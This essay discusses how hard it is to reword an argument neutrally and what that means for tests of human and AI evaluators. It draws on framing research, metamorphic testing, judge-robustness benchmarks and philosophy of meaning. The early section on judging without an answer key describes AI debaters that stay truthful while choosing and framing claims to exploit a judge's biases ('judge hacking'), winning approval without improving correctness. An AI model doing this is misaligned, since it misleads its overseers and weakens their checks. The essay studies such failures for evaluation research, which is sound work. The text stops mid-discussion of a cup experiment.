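# Neutral Rephrasing of Arguments: Why It Is Hard to Specify and What That Means for Tests of Judgment

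## Why a neutral rewording is needed to test a judgment

A neutral rewording of an argument keeps the argument's content and adds no reason or pressure for the reader to change their mind about it. Researchers who study judgment want such rewordings so that they can show someone an argument, show the same person or a comparable one the reworded version, and compare the two judgments. If the judgments differ even though the content is the same, they suspect that the wording was partly responsible.

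An argument is a conclusion together with the reasons and steps that someone offers for it. The evaluator is the person or AI model that judges the argument, and the verdict is the resulting judgment, such as accept or reject, or a score. Content is what an argument says that bears on whether a reader should accept its conclusion. Presentation is everything else about how the author puts it, including word choice, order, emphasis and layout. Psychologists speak of a framing effect when two descriptions that they consider equivalent draw different judgments. The rewording test assumes that a writer can change the presentation without changing the content, but it is far from obvious that anyone can do this reliably.

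### Judging without an answer key

The rewording test is for cases where the examiner has no answer key, since with a key the quickest way to find out whether an evaluator judged well is to look up the answer. Such cases have multiplied as people and weaker AI models have begun checking the work of stronger ones. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that an overseer may be unable to reproduce the reasoning it has to assess. An AI system arguing before that overseer can stay truthful throughout and still choose which correct claims to present and how to order and frame them. Human judges also bring prior beliefs, intuitions and biases, which an advanced system may learn to exploit, a failure that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls "judge hacking". In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou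 (2026) had a hidden answer key and found that an AI judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%, but without the key only the rise would have been visible.

Software engineers have faced a similar difficulty for decades, called the oracle problem, in which the right output of a program may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. Metamorphic testing, which according to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) dates from 1998, avoids this by checking the relation between two outputs instead of checking each against a key. The tester changes an input in a way that has a predictable effect on the right answer, runs the program on both inputs and looks for a mismatch. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a program that labels the sentiment of a text. If the tester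 swaps a word for a synonym with the same sentiment, the label should not change.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to systems whose decisions people cannot grade. Their clearest example is chess. Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling rights should leave its evaluation unchanged, because the board's orientation doesn't affect the game. They generated 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far above human level. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. An amateur who could never beat the engine can see that at least one of two such evaluations is wrong, but can't tell which.

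This is harder with written arguments than with chess. The rules of chess guarantee that the two boards are equivalent, but no similar rules exist for two paragraphs of English.

### An argument to reword

Take the following argument about medical screening.

> One person in 100 has a certain disease. A test detects 90% of people with it and wrongly flags 9% of people without it. So most people who test positive are healthy, and treatment should wait for a second test.

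The figures come from *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011), which uses them for breast cancer screening. They do imply that most people who test positive are healthy. The probability that a person is ill and tests positive is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the probability that a person is healthy and tests positive is 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. The last step, that treatment should wait, also depends on the unstated assumption that a short delay does less harm than treating many healthy people.

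Gigerenzer put the breast cancer question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Of these, 60% believed that a woman who tests positive has an 80% to 90% chance of having cancer, and another 19% put the chance at 1%. Most of these trained doctors would presumably have rejected the screening argument, although its arithmetic is right and nobody had tried to mislead them. This makes the argument a useful example, and later sections alter its words, numbers, order and emphasis.

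### The reasoning of the test

Suppose a doctor reads the screening argument and rejects it, then reads a reworded version and accepts it. The tester reasons like this:

1. The two versions have the same content.
2. A sound verdict depends only on content.
3. The verdicts differ by more than chance.

So presentation moved the verdict.

The first and third premises are enough to support that conclusion. If the content stayed the same, chance is ruled out, and nothing else happened to the doctor between the two readings, only the presentation can explain the different verdicts. The second premise turns this observation into a criticism, because it implies that at least one of the verdicts was unsound.

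That second premise has long been known in the theory of choice as invariance. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, define it as the requirement that a preference between options should not depend on their description. Their best-known demonstration concerns a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One group of 152 respondents chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody dies, and only 22% took the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people cannot be expected to satisfy invariance, and they recommended framing a decision in more than one way to see whether a preference stays the same. This is an early form of the rewording test, although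 they were studying the instability of people's own preferences rather than the influence of someone else's argument.

The invariance principle needs a standard for deciding when two descriptions present the same problem. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman propose that they do if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection. Their example is a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics gave the number of patients who survive, 18% of respondents favoured radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics gave the number who die. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as clinic patients. It is a separate question whether a reader's judgment on reflection is a good enough standard for arguments, rather than for choices between two treatments.

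The third premise is the easiest to check, at least for AI evaluators, because a tester can give a model the identical text twice. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 AI judges and 880 items. Each judge saw an item with one instruction, with the same instruction again, and with a reworded instruction. The researchers then subtracted the judge's disagreement with itself on repeats from its disagreement across wordings. One Claude Haiku model, rating summaries for coherence on a five-point scale, gave the same rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded. With all judges pooled, rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points on coherence ratings and about 3 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Human evaluators are harder to test this way because they remember the first reading. That is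 one reason to give each wording to a separate group, but a difference between groups doesn't show which people would have changed their verdicts.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also acknowledge that the first premise could fail. They call the sameness of their paired instructions a "construct assumption" and note that if it is false, a judge that answers both instructions correctly gets marked as unstable. One of their pairs asks whether a statement is "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other. The researchers list it as an open question whether the two expressions are synonyms for a given judge, though most readers would accept them as such, and they had no independent person or model score the pairs. Those two instructions are very short, and an argument with several steps gives a rewriter many more chances to change the meaning.

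*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) checked more carefully that its rewordings kept the same meaning. It reworded the written safety policy that an AI judge applies, and three annotators certified each rewrite on six points, including the force, scope and exceptions of each rule. The rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond what repetition alone produced. A larger and newer judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no excess flips, so the effect does not occur in every AI evaluator. Like the *JudgeSense* experiment, this one changed the judge's instructions and left the judged item as it was. Rewording the argument itself is more delicate, because its words are the evidence that the evaluator has to weigh.

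Even with all three premises in place, the tester has shown only that presentation moved the verdict. The claim that someone or something manipulated the evaluator needs another premise:

4. Nothing legitimate in the presentation could have moved the verdict.

The doctor's case shows why the fourth premise is needed. The reworded version may have been easier to follow, so that the doctor saw for the first time what the percentages imply. The content would then be the same, and the verdicts would differ by more than chance because of the presentation, but the new verdict would correct the doctor's earlier mistake. A tester who skipped the fourth premise would count this improvement as a sign of manipulation and raise a false alarm by flagging a sound and honestly presented argument. Better understanding is one of several innocent explanations, and any one of them is enough to make the inference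 invalid.

The tester can measure whether verdicts differ by more than chance, and can adopt the standard that sound verdicts follow content. The test also depends on two premises about the rewording, that it kept the content and that it gave the evaluator no legitimate reason to judge differently. A neutral rewording makes both true. If either is false, a good evaluator may be right to change its verdict.

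### A test suite built on the assumption

Current tests of AI judges mostly assume, sometimes explicitly, that their rewordings are neutral. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from RAND, the American research organisation, that generates reworded and altered versions of the texts an AI judge has to grade. The paraphrase test rewords a response on the condition that its "underlying meaning and factual content" stay the same, so a robust judge should give it the same score. Other tests change only spacing and indentation, make the text longer or shorter, or resubmit it unchanged. The label-flip test keeps a response's topic and structure but rewrites it so that it clearly breaks the grading rules or reverses the correct label, which should lead a reliable judge to change its decision.

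Dev and colleagues tried the library on four judge models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They drew ten texts from each of three benchmarks. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, HarmBench contains responses that may be harmful, and Fortress contains responses to requests that bear on national security and public safety. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote the altered versions, and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. Human reviewers then saw no need for edits. The four judges' mean scores were as follows.

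| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text again | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The paraphrase row is weaker evidence that wording sways judges than it appears to be. Each figure is the share of items on which the judge's score matched the target score, so a judge that misgrades an essay and its paraphrase in exactly the same way can fail the item even though its verdict didn't change. The row for identical text gives some idea of how much this matters. Judges did worse on paraphrases than on unaltered text only on Fortress. On Persuade they did better on the paraphrases, which is hard to reconcile with paraphrasing being the problem. There are too few texts to give any of these gaps much weight.

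The assumption that both versions are equal in quality is also less secure in some tests than in others. The longer versions in the length test contain "additional explanation", which Dev and colleagues treat as leaving quality unchanged. That may be fair for a list of facts, but an explanation added to an argument can be a new reason, which makes it part of the content.

The label-flip test is needed because a judge that accepts everything passes every paraphrase test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly invariant. On Fortress, where judges mostly answer yes or no, the label-flip score of 50% is what random guessing would achieve.

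Chen and colleagues classify an edit by whether it changes the correct verdict, regardless of the edit's size. Adding two words can reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it the same. The classification also depends on the criterion, since making a text more formal is harmless when the judge has to say whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but not when the judge has to rate its tone. To classify an edit, a tester needs to know something about the correct verdict, even though the test is meant for cases where that verdict is unknown. Chen and colleagues relied on human annotators, who can tell that "may improve performance in this basin" and "improves performance in all basins" are different claims. Their seven AI judges kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Most of the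 stability that a paraphrase test would have credited to them was therefore a failure to detect meaningful changes.

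## When two wordings make the same argument

The rewording test works only if the original and the new version have the same content. Checking this requires a standard for what counts as the same, and philosophers and logicians have proposed several. They range from loose standards that let a writer change almost everything to the strictest, which forbid changing a word. Most apply to single sentences, which is a reasonable place to begin because a rewriter usually works one sentence at a time.

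### Sentences true in the same circumstances

Two statements are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "Nobody under 40 has the disease" and "nobody with the disease is under 40" are equivalent in this sense, and it is hard to think of an argument in which swapping them should matter.

The standard fails for statements that cannot be false. They are true in every circumstance, so they are all equivalent to one another. *Cognitive synonymy* (Berto and Hornischer, 2023) gives the examples "equilateral triangles are equiangular" and "7 + 5 = 12", only one of which is about triangles. The calculation behind the screening argument consists of statements like this. If a rewriter replaced "0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009" with "7 + 5 = 12", the new text would be logically equivalent to the old one but useless as a calculation.

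Ordinary English also makes it hard to tell whether two sentences are logically equivalent. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, "200 people will be saved" matches "400 people will die" only if 200 means exactly 200 and everyone else dies. If a reader takes the first sentence to mean "at least 200", the two are not equivalent. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, writes only that the contents of such pairs "seem to be" logically equivalent. She argues that people who respond differently to them may be noticing real differences in meaning, although psychologists have usually treated these responses as errors of reasoning.

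Some philosophers still defend the loose standard. According to *Saying the Same Thing* (2026), Timothy Williamson identifies the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. He attributes the apparent counterexamples to the different guises under which people encounter a content and to their fallible rules of thumb. The paper replies that one can produce such counterexamples without limit. For the rewording test, the dispute is partly about whether to count the difference between two wordings as content or presentation. If Williamson is right, replacing the multiplication with "7 + 5 = 12" changes only the presentation, but then a good evaluator must take some aspects of presentation into account.

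### What follows from a sentence

In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the logician Frege defined two judgments as having the same conceptual content if everything that follows from one, when combined with other judgments, also follows from the other when combined with those same judgments. His example is "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". He granted that one might detect a slight difference in meaning, but he thought the agreement outweighed it. He observed that speakers choose a sentence's subject to direct the listener's attention, which can help the listener see how the statement relates to others. He left these effects out of his logical notation because they don't change what follows from a judgment.

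Frege's standard is close to the definition of content that the rewording test needs, since it keeps whatever bears on a conclusion and discards the rest. It correctly counts the active and passive versions of a sentence as having the same content. But Frege set no limit on the number of steps used to derive a consequence, and without a limit, all truths of logic have the same consequences. He hoped to show that arithmetic was part of logic. If he was right, exchanging "0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009" for "7 + 5 = 12" also passes his standard. A limit on the number of steps would exclude this exchange, but then whether two wordings have the same content would depend on how much reasoning a particular reader can do, which is what Simon's computational equivalence is meant to capture.

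Frege later replaced conceptual content with a distinction between reference, the thing an expression picks out, and sense, the way the expression presents it. He also set aside a further ingredient, which English-speaking philosophers usually call tone. In notes on logic from 1897, he held that "this dog howled the whole night" and "this cur howled the whole night" express the same thought. The contempt in "cur" belongs to the tone. He treated the contrast between "and" and "but" similarly.

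A neutral rewording can't simply remove an argument's tone, because tone and content tend to change together. In *Analysing Language of the Dynamics of Ethos and Emotions in Rephrased Arguments*, Budzynska, Koszowy and colleagues (2024) collected rephrasings from political debates and social media. In one, "Clinton is going to increase regulations all over the place" becomes "Clinton is going to regulate these businesses out of existence". The new version is angrier, but it also adds a prediction that businesses will close. A rewriter who toned it down would have to decide whether that prediction was serious.

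Frege sometimes suggested another test: two sentences have the same sense if nobody could rationally accept one and not the other. This test is stricter than logical equivalence because it separates an obvious truth from one that takes a long proof. But Berto and Hornischer point out that hardly any competent speaker could rationally accept "2 is a number" while refusing "triangles have three angles". The test can therefore assign the same sense to two unrelated claims because both are obvious.

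### Whether any two expressions are synonyms

A stricter standard allows a writer to replace an expression only with a synonym. In *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, Church (1954) gave "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" as an example of synonyms. He did not count "a period of two weeks" as a synonym for either, because getting from two weeks to fourteen days takes a multiplication, even if everyone knows the answer.

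The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1949 that no two expressions have exactly the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out his reasoning.

1. It doesn't help to say that synonyms share an abstract object called a meaning, because nobody can tell when two words share one. People can, however, investigate which things a word applies to. Call these things its extension.
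2. Having the same extension is not enough for having the same meaning. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning.
3. Compounds bring out the difference. Some pictures are centaur-pictures without being unicorn-pictures. So two words have the same meaning only if they have the same extension and the compounds formed from them also have the same extensions.
4. A compound can separate any two words. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description, and it is not an unmarried-man-description.
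5. So no two different words have exactly the same meaning.

Goodman accepted this result and concluded that likeness of meaning comes in degrees. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ only when used in contrived compounds, they are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur", which differ even in ordinary phrases such as "picture of a unicorn" and "picture of a centaur".

The fourth step is the most obvious one to attack, because the phrase in it is itself a piece of language and the compound classifies it partly by its words. Berto and Hornischer make a related point about substitution tests for synonymy. If a test allows contexts such as "Jane literally said that ...", only identical wording can pass, and the test no longer measures meaning. Root (1977), in *Nelson Goodman and the logical articulation of nominal compounds*, objects to the third step. He argues that expressions like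 "unicorn-picture" do not support Goodman's criterion, and that Goodman's account of them would make English impossible to learn. His worry is presumably that if the parts of such a compound do not determine what it applies to, a learner would have to learn every compound separately.

Church offers a different kind of reply, though he was answering the philosopher Benson Mates rather than Goodman. People can create synonyms by stipulating that a new word means the same as an existing phrase. Mates had suggested that even then someone might doubt whether everyone who believes that a consulate lasted less than a fortnight also believes that it lasted less than a period of fourteen days. Nobody doubts the same statement with "fortnight" in both places, so the two expressions would not be interchangeable. Church translated the example into German, which has no single word for a fortnight. Both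 statements then become the same German sentence, so nobody can doubt one without doubting the other. He concluded that the supposed doubt was about English words.

The replies make it plausible that synonyms exist for most practical purposes, but they do not refute Goodman if he may use any compound he likes. In most cases, his result does little to weaken the rewording test. An argument about when to start treatment contains no compounds like "bachelor-description", and a doctor has no reason to judge it differently because it gives the delay as fourteen days instead of two weeks. But the result does rule out requiring a neutral rewording to mean exactly the same as the original.

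Requiring the meanings to be very similar isn't enough, because small differences can add up over a series of rewordings. Berto and Hornischer illustrate this with the Monty Python sketch in which a customer keeps finding new ways to say that his parrot is dead. Each expression may be a fair substitute for the one before it, while the last is a poor substitute for the first. A more serious case is an algebraic derivation in which each line is a trivial change from the one before, but the last is far from obvious given the first. A tester who accepts every trivial change as keeping the content must also accept that the last line has the same content as the first.

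Similarity also causes trouble when rewriters combine small changes. Berto and Hornischer describe Hannes Leitgeb's proof that some modest assumptions about similarity conflict. He assumed that a chain of similar sentences, however long, can connect any sentence to any other. He also assumed that similarity survives when one adds "not" to both sentences or joins similar sentences with "and" or "or", and that no logical truth is similar to a contradiction. Leitgeb took a chain running from a logical truth to a contradiction and repeatedly shortened it until a logical truth was directly next to a contradiction, and therefore similar to it. One way to resolve the conflict is to deny that similar parts always make similar wholes. A tester who has approved each reworded clause would then still need to check the whole argument.

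Synonyms can make an argument harder to follow even when every replacement is accurate. Replacing one occurrence of a word but not another hides the fact that both places concern the same thing. *Cognition and Recognition* reports that several philosophers think "Greeks prefer Greeks" and "Greeks prefer Hellenes" express different propositions, because only the first repeats a word. That may be too strict for single sentences, but in arguments the repetition often connects the premises. The screening argument already has this weakness. It describes one event, a positive result, as the test "detecting" people, then as "flagging" them, and then as people who "test positive". Using "test positive" throughout would make the argument easier to follow, although every replacement would be a near-synonym.

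### What a sentence is about

Some recent accounts of content distinguish between some logically equivalent sentences, but not between every pair of wordings. In *The Logic of Framing Effects*, Berto and Özgün (2023) divide a sentence's content into the circumstances in which it is true and its topic. In their main example, doctors tend to recommend surgery when they hear that 90% of patients survive the first month, but not when they hear that 10% die in that month. The two sentences are equally easy to read, and every doctor has the concepts of survival and death. The difference is that only the second gets the doctor thinking about death.

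The theory separates what a person has in mind at the moment, in working memory, from the much larger store in long-term memory. A person actively believes a statement if two conditions hold:

- The information in working memory entails the statement.
- The topic of the statement is part of the topic that the person is thinking about.

The word "not" adds no topic of its own, and "and" and "or" merge the topics of the sentences they join. A doctor can therefore have the survival figure in working memory without actively believing the mortality figure, even while knowing, in long-term memory, that each implies the other.

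This fits the surgery example well, but it doesn't cover differences of order, because the theory provably treats "A and B" and "B and A" alike. Berto and Özgün acknowledge this. They give the example of a shopper who stops at the first satisfactory item in a list of search results, and they recommend a different kind of model for that case.

The theory has a bigger limitation for arguments. Under one axiom, roughly, a person who believes something and is thinking about the topic of one of its consequences also believes that consequence. The consequence has to follow by reasoning alone, but it may take any number of steps. Gigerenzer's gynaecologists had the figures, and the question directed their attention to the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer. The theory implies that they should have believed the right answer, but most of them greatly overestimated the chance. Berto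 and Özgün chose examples that need no calculation, so the theory doesn't fail at what they meant it to do. But the result does mean that two versions of an argument people find hard can't differ only in topic.

A new topic does not always bring a new reason. Someone who knows that 90% of patients survive an operation learns nothing more about it from hearing that 10% die. The logic of framing describes how limited thinkers respond to the change of topic, but it does not settle whether the change should affect their verdict.

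### Why whole arguments need a finer standard

Logical equivalence fails in a more basic way as a test of whether two wordings make the same whole argument. Whenever the premises of a valid argument are true, its intermediate steps and conclusion are true too, so adding them to the premises rules out no further possibilities. A hundred-page proof, taken as a collection of statements, is therefore logically equivalent to a list of its premises.

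If logical equivalence were the standard, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would count as equivalent to a one-line argument that the axioms he used are true and so the theorem is true. A referee who accepted the proof and rejected the one-line version would be right to do so, because the steps are part of what a referee has to judge. A rewording test that relied on logical equivalence would mark that referee as inconsistent.

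The same holds on a smaller scale for the screening argument, which goes straight from the three rates to the claim that most people who test positive are healthy. A version that also gave the two products, 0.009 and 0.0891, would rule out no further possibilities, but readers could see from it why the claim is true. Whether it would be a different argument depends on whether the calculation counts as a new reason or as help in seeing the reasons already there.

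### When two derivations are the same proof

Proof theorists, who study proofs as mathematical objects, have tried to say when two derivations differ only on the surface. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz worked with natural deduction, a system in which each logical word has a rule for introducing it and a rule for using it. A derivation takes a detour when it introduces a logical word and immediately uses it again. Here is a derivation of three lines that does so:

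1. One person in 100 has the disease. The test detects 90% of people with it. (two premises)
2. One person in 100 has the disease, and the test detects 90% of people with it. (joining the premises with "and")
3. One person in 100 has the disease. (keeping the first half of line 2)

The "and" serves no purpose, and removing the detour leaves only the first premise. Prawitz showed how to remove detours step by step until none are left, which gives the derivation's normal form. In *Ideas and Results in Proof Theory* (1971), he discussed the proposal that two derivations represent the same proof if they reduce to the same normal form. Under this proposal, such padding makes no difference, since the derivation above is the same proof as a bare statement of its first premise.

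Even in this small example, the rewording drops the premise about the 90% detection rate. The conclusion never needed that premise, but if the premise were false, an evaluator could reasonably mark down the version that used it.

Detours can also be useful. Suppose someone proves that most people who test positive on the screening test are healthy whenever fewer than one person in 11 has the disease, then applies this rule to a disease that affects one person in 100. The threshold of one in 11 comes from solving 0.90*r* < 0.09(1 − *r*), where *r* is the proportion of people who are ill. The general rule is a detour, and removing it leaves the same calculation with 0.01 in place of *r*. The proposal counts the two derivations as the same proof. But only the longer one shows how common the disease would have to be before the conclusion failed, which is useful to a doctor who doubts the figure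 of one in 100.

Removing detours can also make a proof much longer. George Boolos's *Don't Eliminate Cut* (1984) describes an inference that has a short derivation with detours but needs more symbols than anyone could write down in a method that forbids them. Nobody could check the longer version, so an evaluator who accepted only the short one would hardly be showing bias.

The proposal also has technical problems. Kosta Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* (2003) compares it with another, which looks at how far each derivation can be generalised. From "A and A" one can infer A by keeping the first half or the second, and the results look identical on the page. But if the premise is changed to "A and B", the first derivation yields A and the second yields B, so the derivations work differently. The two proposals agree for simple parts of logic but disagree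 in richer systems. In classical logic, which most mathematicians use, natural ways of extending Prawitz's reductions make all proofs of a conclusion from the same premises count as one proof, which would bring back the trouble with the referee.

All of this assumes that someone has turned the argument into a formal derivation. The first part of the screening argument can be formalized this way. The last part, that treatment should wait for a second test, does not follow logically from the stated figures, so there is no derivation to reduce until someone supplies the missing premises.

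### Reconstructing an argument from ordinary prose

Argumentation theorists face this problem whenever they analyse a speech or an article. In *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (2004), Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst describe four operations for turning ordinary prose into an explicit argument. The analyst deletes what isn't part of the argument, adds what the author left unstated, replaces unclear or varying expressions with clear ones, and rearranges the parts to show which claims support which. A rewriter who wants to keep the content does much the same, and each operation requires a decision about what the author meant.

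Suppose the screening argument had also included the sentence "I have run screening programmes for twenty years." An analyst might delete it as an aside. But if it was meant to support the figures, which are given without a source, deleting it removes a reason to believe them.

Substituting one word for another can also change an argument. The argument's conclusion is that treatment "should" wait, and a rewriter who needs to clarify that word has to choose between "must" and "had better", which affects how strong the reasons have to be. In the debates that Budzynska and colleagues studied, a moderator told the politician Lincoln Chafee that he had been a Republican, and he answered that he had been a *liberal* Republican. They classify this as a rephrasing, which they define as keeping the core of a statement and adding something new. Here the added word turns an accusation into a defence.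 Their annotators agreed quite well on which statements were rephrasings, with an average agreement score of 0.77, but their confidence in their own decisions was only about 0.57 because so many cases were borderline.

To rearrange an argument, the rewriter has to know which claims are reasons and which are conclusions. In the screening argument, the word "so" shows that the recommendation to wait is the conclusion, but authors often leave such words out. Without "so", the recommendation could be a hospital policy mentioned alongside the figures rather than a conclusion drawn from them.

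Addition gives the most room for disagreement. The screening argument needs some premise about the cost of waiting, and there are several candidates:

- If most people who test positive are healthy, treatment should wait for a second test.
- A short delay does less harm than treating many healthy people.
- Nobody should receive treatment for a disease that they probably do not have.

Any of these premises would connect the figures to the recommendation, given a few obvious assumptions. The first is what van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the logical minimum. It commits the author to nothing beyond the step already taken, but it also explains nothing. They prefer the pragmatic optimum, a more informative premise that the author can fairly be held to, and the second candidate looks like a reasonable choice. The third is far stronger and would be false in some emergencies, when doctors treat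 a suspected infection at once because waiting could kill the patient.

An evaluator could therefore accept the argument with the second premise and reject it with the third, and be right both times. Even adding the premise the author relied on all along, which in one sense leaves the content unchanged, could justifiably change a verdict. A doctor who knows that this disease progresses within days may overlook the gap in the original but object once the premise is stated.

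### The dilemma of strict and loose standards

It is hard for a tester to write a general rule for approving rewordings. A rule that requires exactly the same meaning would, by Goodman's argument, approve only the identical text, and showing an evaluator the same text twice tests only whether they are consistent. A rule that requires only logical equivalence would approve the one-line argument for Fermat's Last Theorem as a rewording of Wiles's proof, even though the two deserve different verdicts.

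Some intermediate standards are too strict and too loose at once. Suppose a standard treats two wordings as having the same content when they have the same truth conditions and the same topic. A rewriter then may not change "90% survive" to "10% die", even for a reader who immediately works out each figure from the other. Yet the rewriter may delete every line of a calculation if its topic appears elsewhere in the argument.

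None of this proves that a better rule is impossible. But the failures are unsurprising, because these standards all define sameness without reference to what the evaluator has to decide.

### The same for what purpose?

One reply is that sameness has always been relative to a purpose, and that people manage well with it. Donald Davidson's *On Saying That* (1968) analyses the sentence "Galileo said that the Earth moves". On his analysis, the reporter utters "the Earth moves" and adds that this utterance and one of Galileo's make the two of them "samesayers". Their words must differ, because Galileo did not speak English. Davidson did not define samesaying, and relied instead on people's ability to recognise when one utterance matches another well enough.

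Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), stressed how loosely a report can match what someone said. If a man lists every garment he put on, we can truthfully report that he said he got dressed. In another conversation the same report would be misleading, for example if a detective wanted to know the colour of his shoes. Cappelen and Lepore concluded that a correct report of what someone said is a poor guide to what their sentence means. The same dependence on context arises in research on language technology. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning, but notes that "we met at the club" and "we met at the nightclub" are paraphrases only if the club is a nightclub.

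Frege held a similar view of his own notation. He compared it to a microscope, which is excellent for certain scientific work and useless for everything else. He never claimed that conceptual content was all that mattered in ordinary speech.

The reply is right that a tester does not need a single standard for every argument. For a statistics examiner marking only the arithmetic, the second and third premises about waiting are interchangeable because neither affects the 9%, but for a hospital committee deciding when to start treatment, they make different arguments. The reply also makes Goodman's result less of a problem, since the committee can ignore any difference that appears only in contrived compounds.

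It is less helpful for saying which differences the committee can ignore. The committee has to decide whether to accept the conclusion, so for its purpose two versions are the same if no difference between them is relevant to that decision. This repeats the definition of content, and it brings back the difficulty that Chen and colleagues met in classifying edits, which is that the tester already has to know something about the right verdict.

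Sometimes it takes little knowledge to judge whether two wordings make the same argument, as it did with the rotated chessboards. Someone with no medical training can tell that "fortnight" and "fourteen days" describe the same delay. But it takes medical knowledge to see how much depends on the exact form of the premise about the harm of waiting. The tester also has to state the purpose and the permitted changes before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, a tester who dislikes the result can always blame a difference in meaning between the two versions, since there will always be one if Goodman was right.

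## What a speaker's choice of words tells the listener

Frege's standard and its rivals cover only the two sentences being compared, but listeners often also consider the person who chose between them. If a colleague mentions that a screening test misses 10% of cases, a doctor may suspect that 10% is a lot for a test of this kind. The colleague could have said that the test detects 90% of cases, which is true in exactly the same circumstances. But the doctor's suspicion is reasonable if people tend to mention misses when they are more common than usual.

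### Information equivalence

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) call two wordings information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Otherwise, the wording "leaks" information. On their view, a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the two wordings are information equivalent, which logical equivalence doesn't guarantee.

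Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that two logically equivalent statements can tell a reader different things. Whatever follows from one statement also follows from the other, but the reader first learns that somebody made the statement, and "she said that the test detects 90% of cases" is not logically equivalent to "she said that it misses 10%". They suspect that experimenters overlooked this because they pictured their materials as facts put directly into participants' heads.

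The inference is a simple application of Bayes' rule. Let "A" and "B" be the two wordings a speaker might use, and let C be some background fact that the listener is unsure about. Suppose the speaker is more likely to say "A" when C is true than when it is false:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Then C is more probable after the listener hears "A" than after the listener hears "B":

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

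Here is an invented calculation for the screening test. Call the test poor if most rival tests miss fewer than 10% of cases, and suppose the reader thinks at the outset that there is a 50% chance of this. Suppose also that authors who know the test is poor write "misses 10% of cases" 60% of the time, and that other authors do so only 20% of the time. Otherwise they write "detects 90% of cases". Then:

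- P(poor | "misses") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%
- P(poor | "detects") = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33%

Both readers know that the test finds nine cases in ten, but they have good reason to disagree about how it compares with its rivals. If the author had chosen the wording by coin toss, both readers would have stayed at 50% on that question, and the two wordings would have been information equivalent.

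Whether this difference matters depends on what the reader has to judge and what they already know. Someone checking the claim that most people who test positive are healthy can ignore it, since the 9% doesn't depend on how other tests perform. A committee deciding whether treatment should wait for a second test might care a good deal, because if better tests exist, the second one could be much more informative than the first. But a specialist who has the figures for every other test learns nothing from the choice between "detects" and "misses". So the same two wordings can be information equivalent for one reader but not for another.

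The screening argument includes no comparison with other tests, so a reader who infers one from the word "misses" is relying on presentation. Philosophers usually treat such information as implied by the use of a sentence, although *Meaning and framing* (Fisher 2020) discusses whether it could be part of the sentence's meaning. Either way, the information is evidence, and responding to it is a second innocent explanation for a changed verdict, alongside better understanding.

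### Cups, dice and research teams

The calculation assumed that authors' word choices depend on what they know. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested this in 2003 by asking people to describe a four-ounce cup filled to the two-ounce line. *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (Joyful Public Speaking, 2018) reports that 88% of their participants called the cup half full if it had previously been empty, compared with 31% if it had previously been full.

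They also tested listeners. In the scenario, as Fisher describes it, Mary leaves her kitchen, comes back to find that the contents of a glass have changed, and describes what she sees. Participants then said whether the glass had more likely been full or empty before.

| Mary's description | Participants who said the glass had been empty |
|---|---|
| A quarter full | 65% |
| Three quarters empty | 6% |
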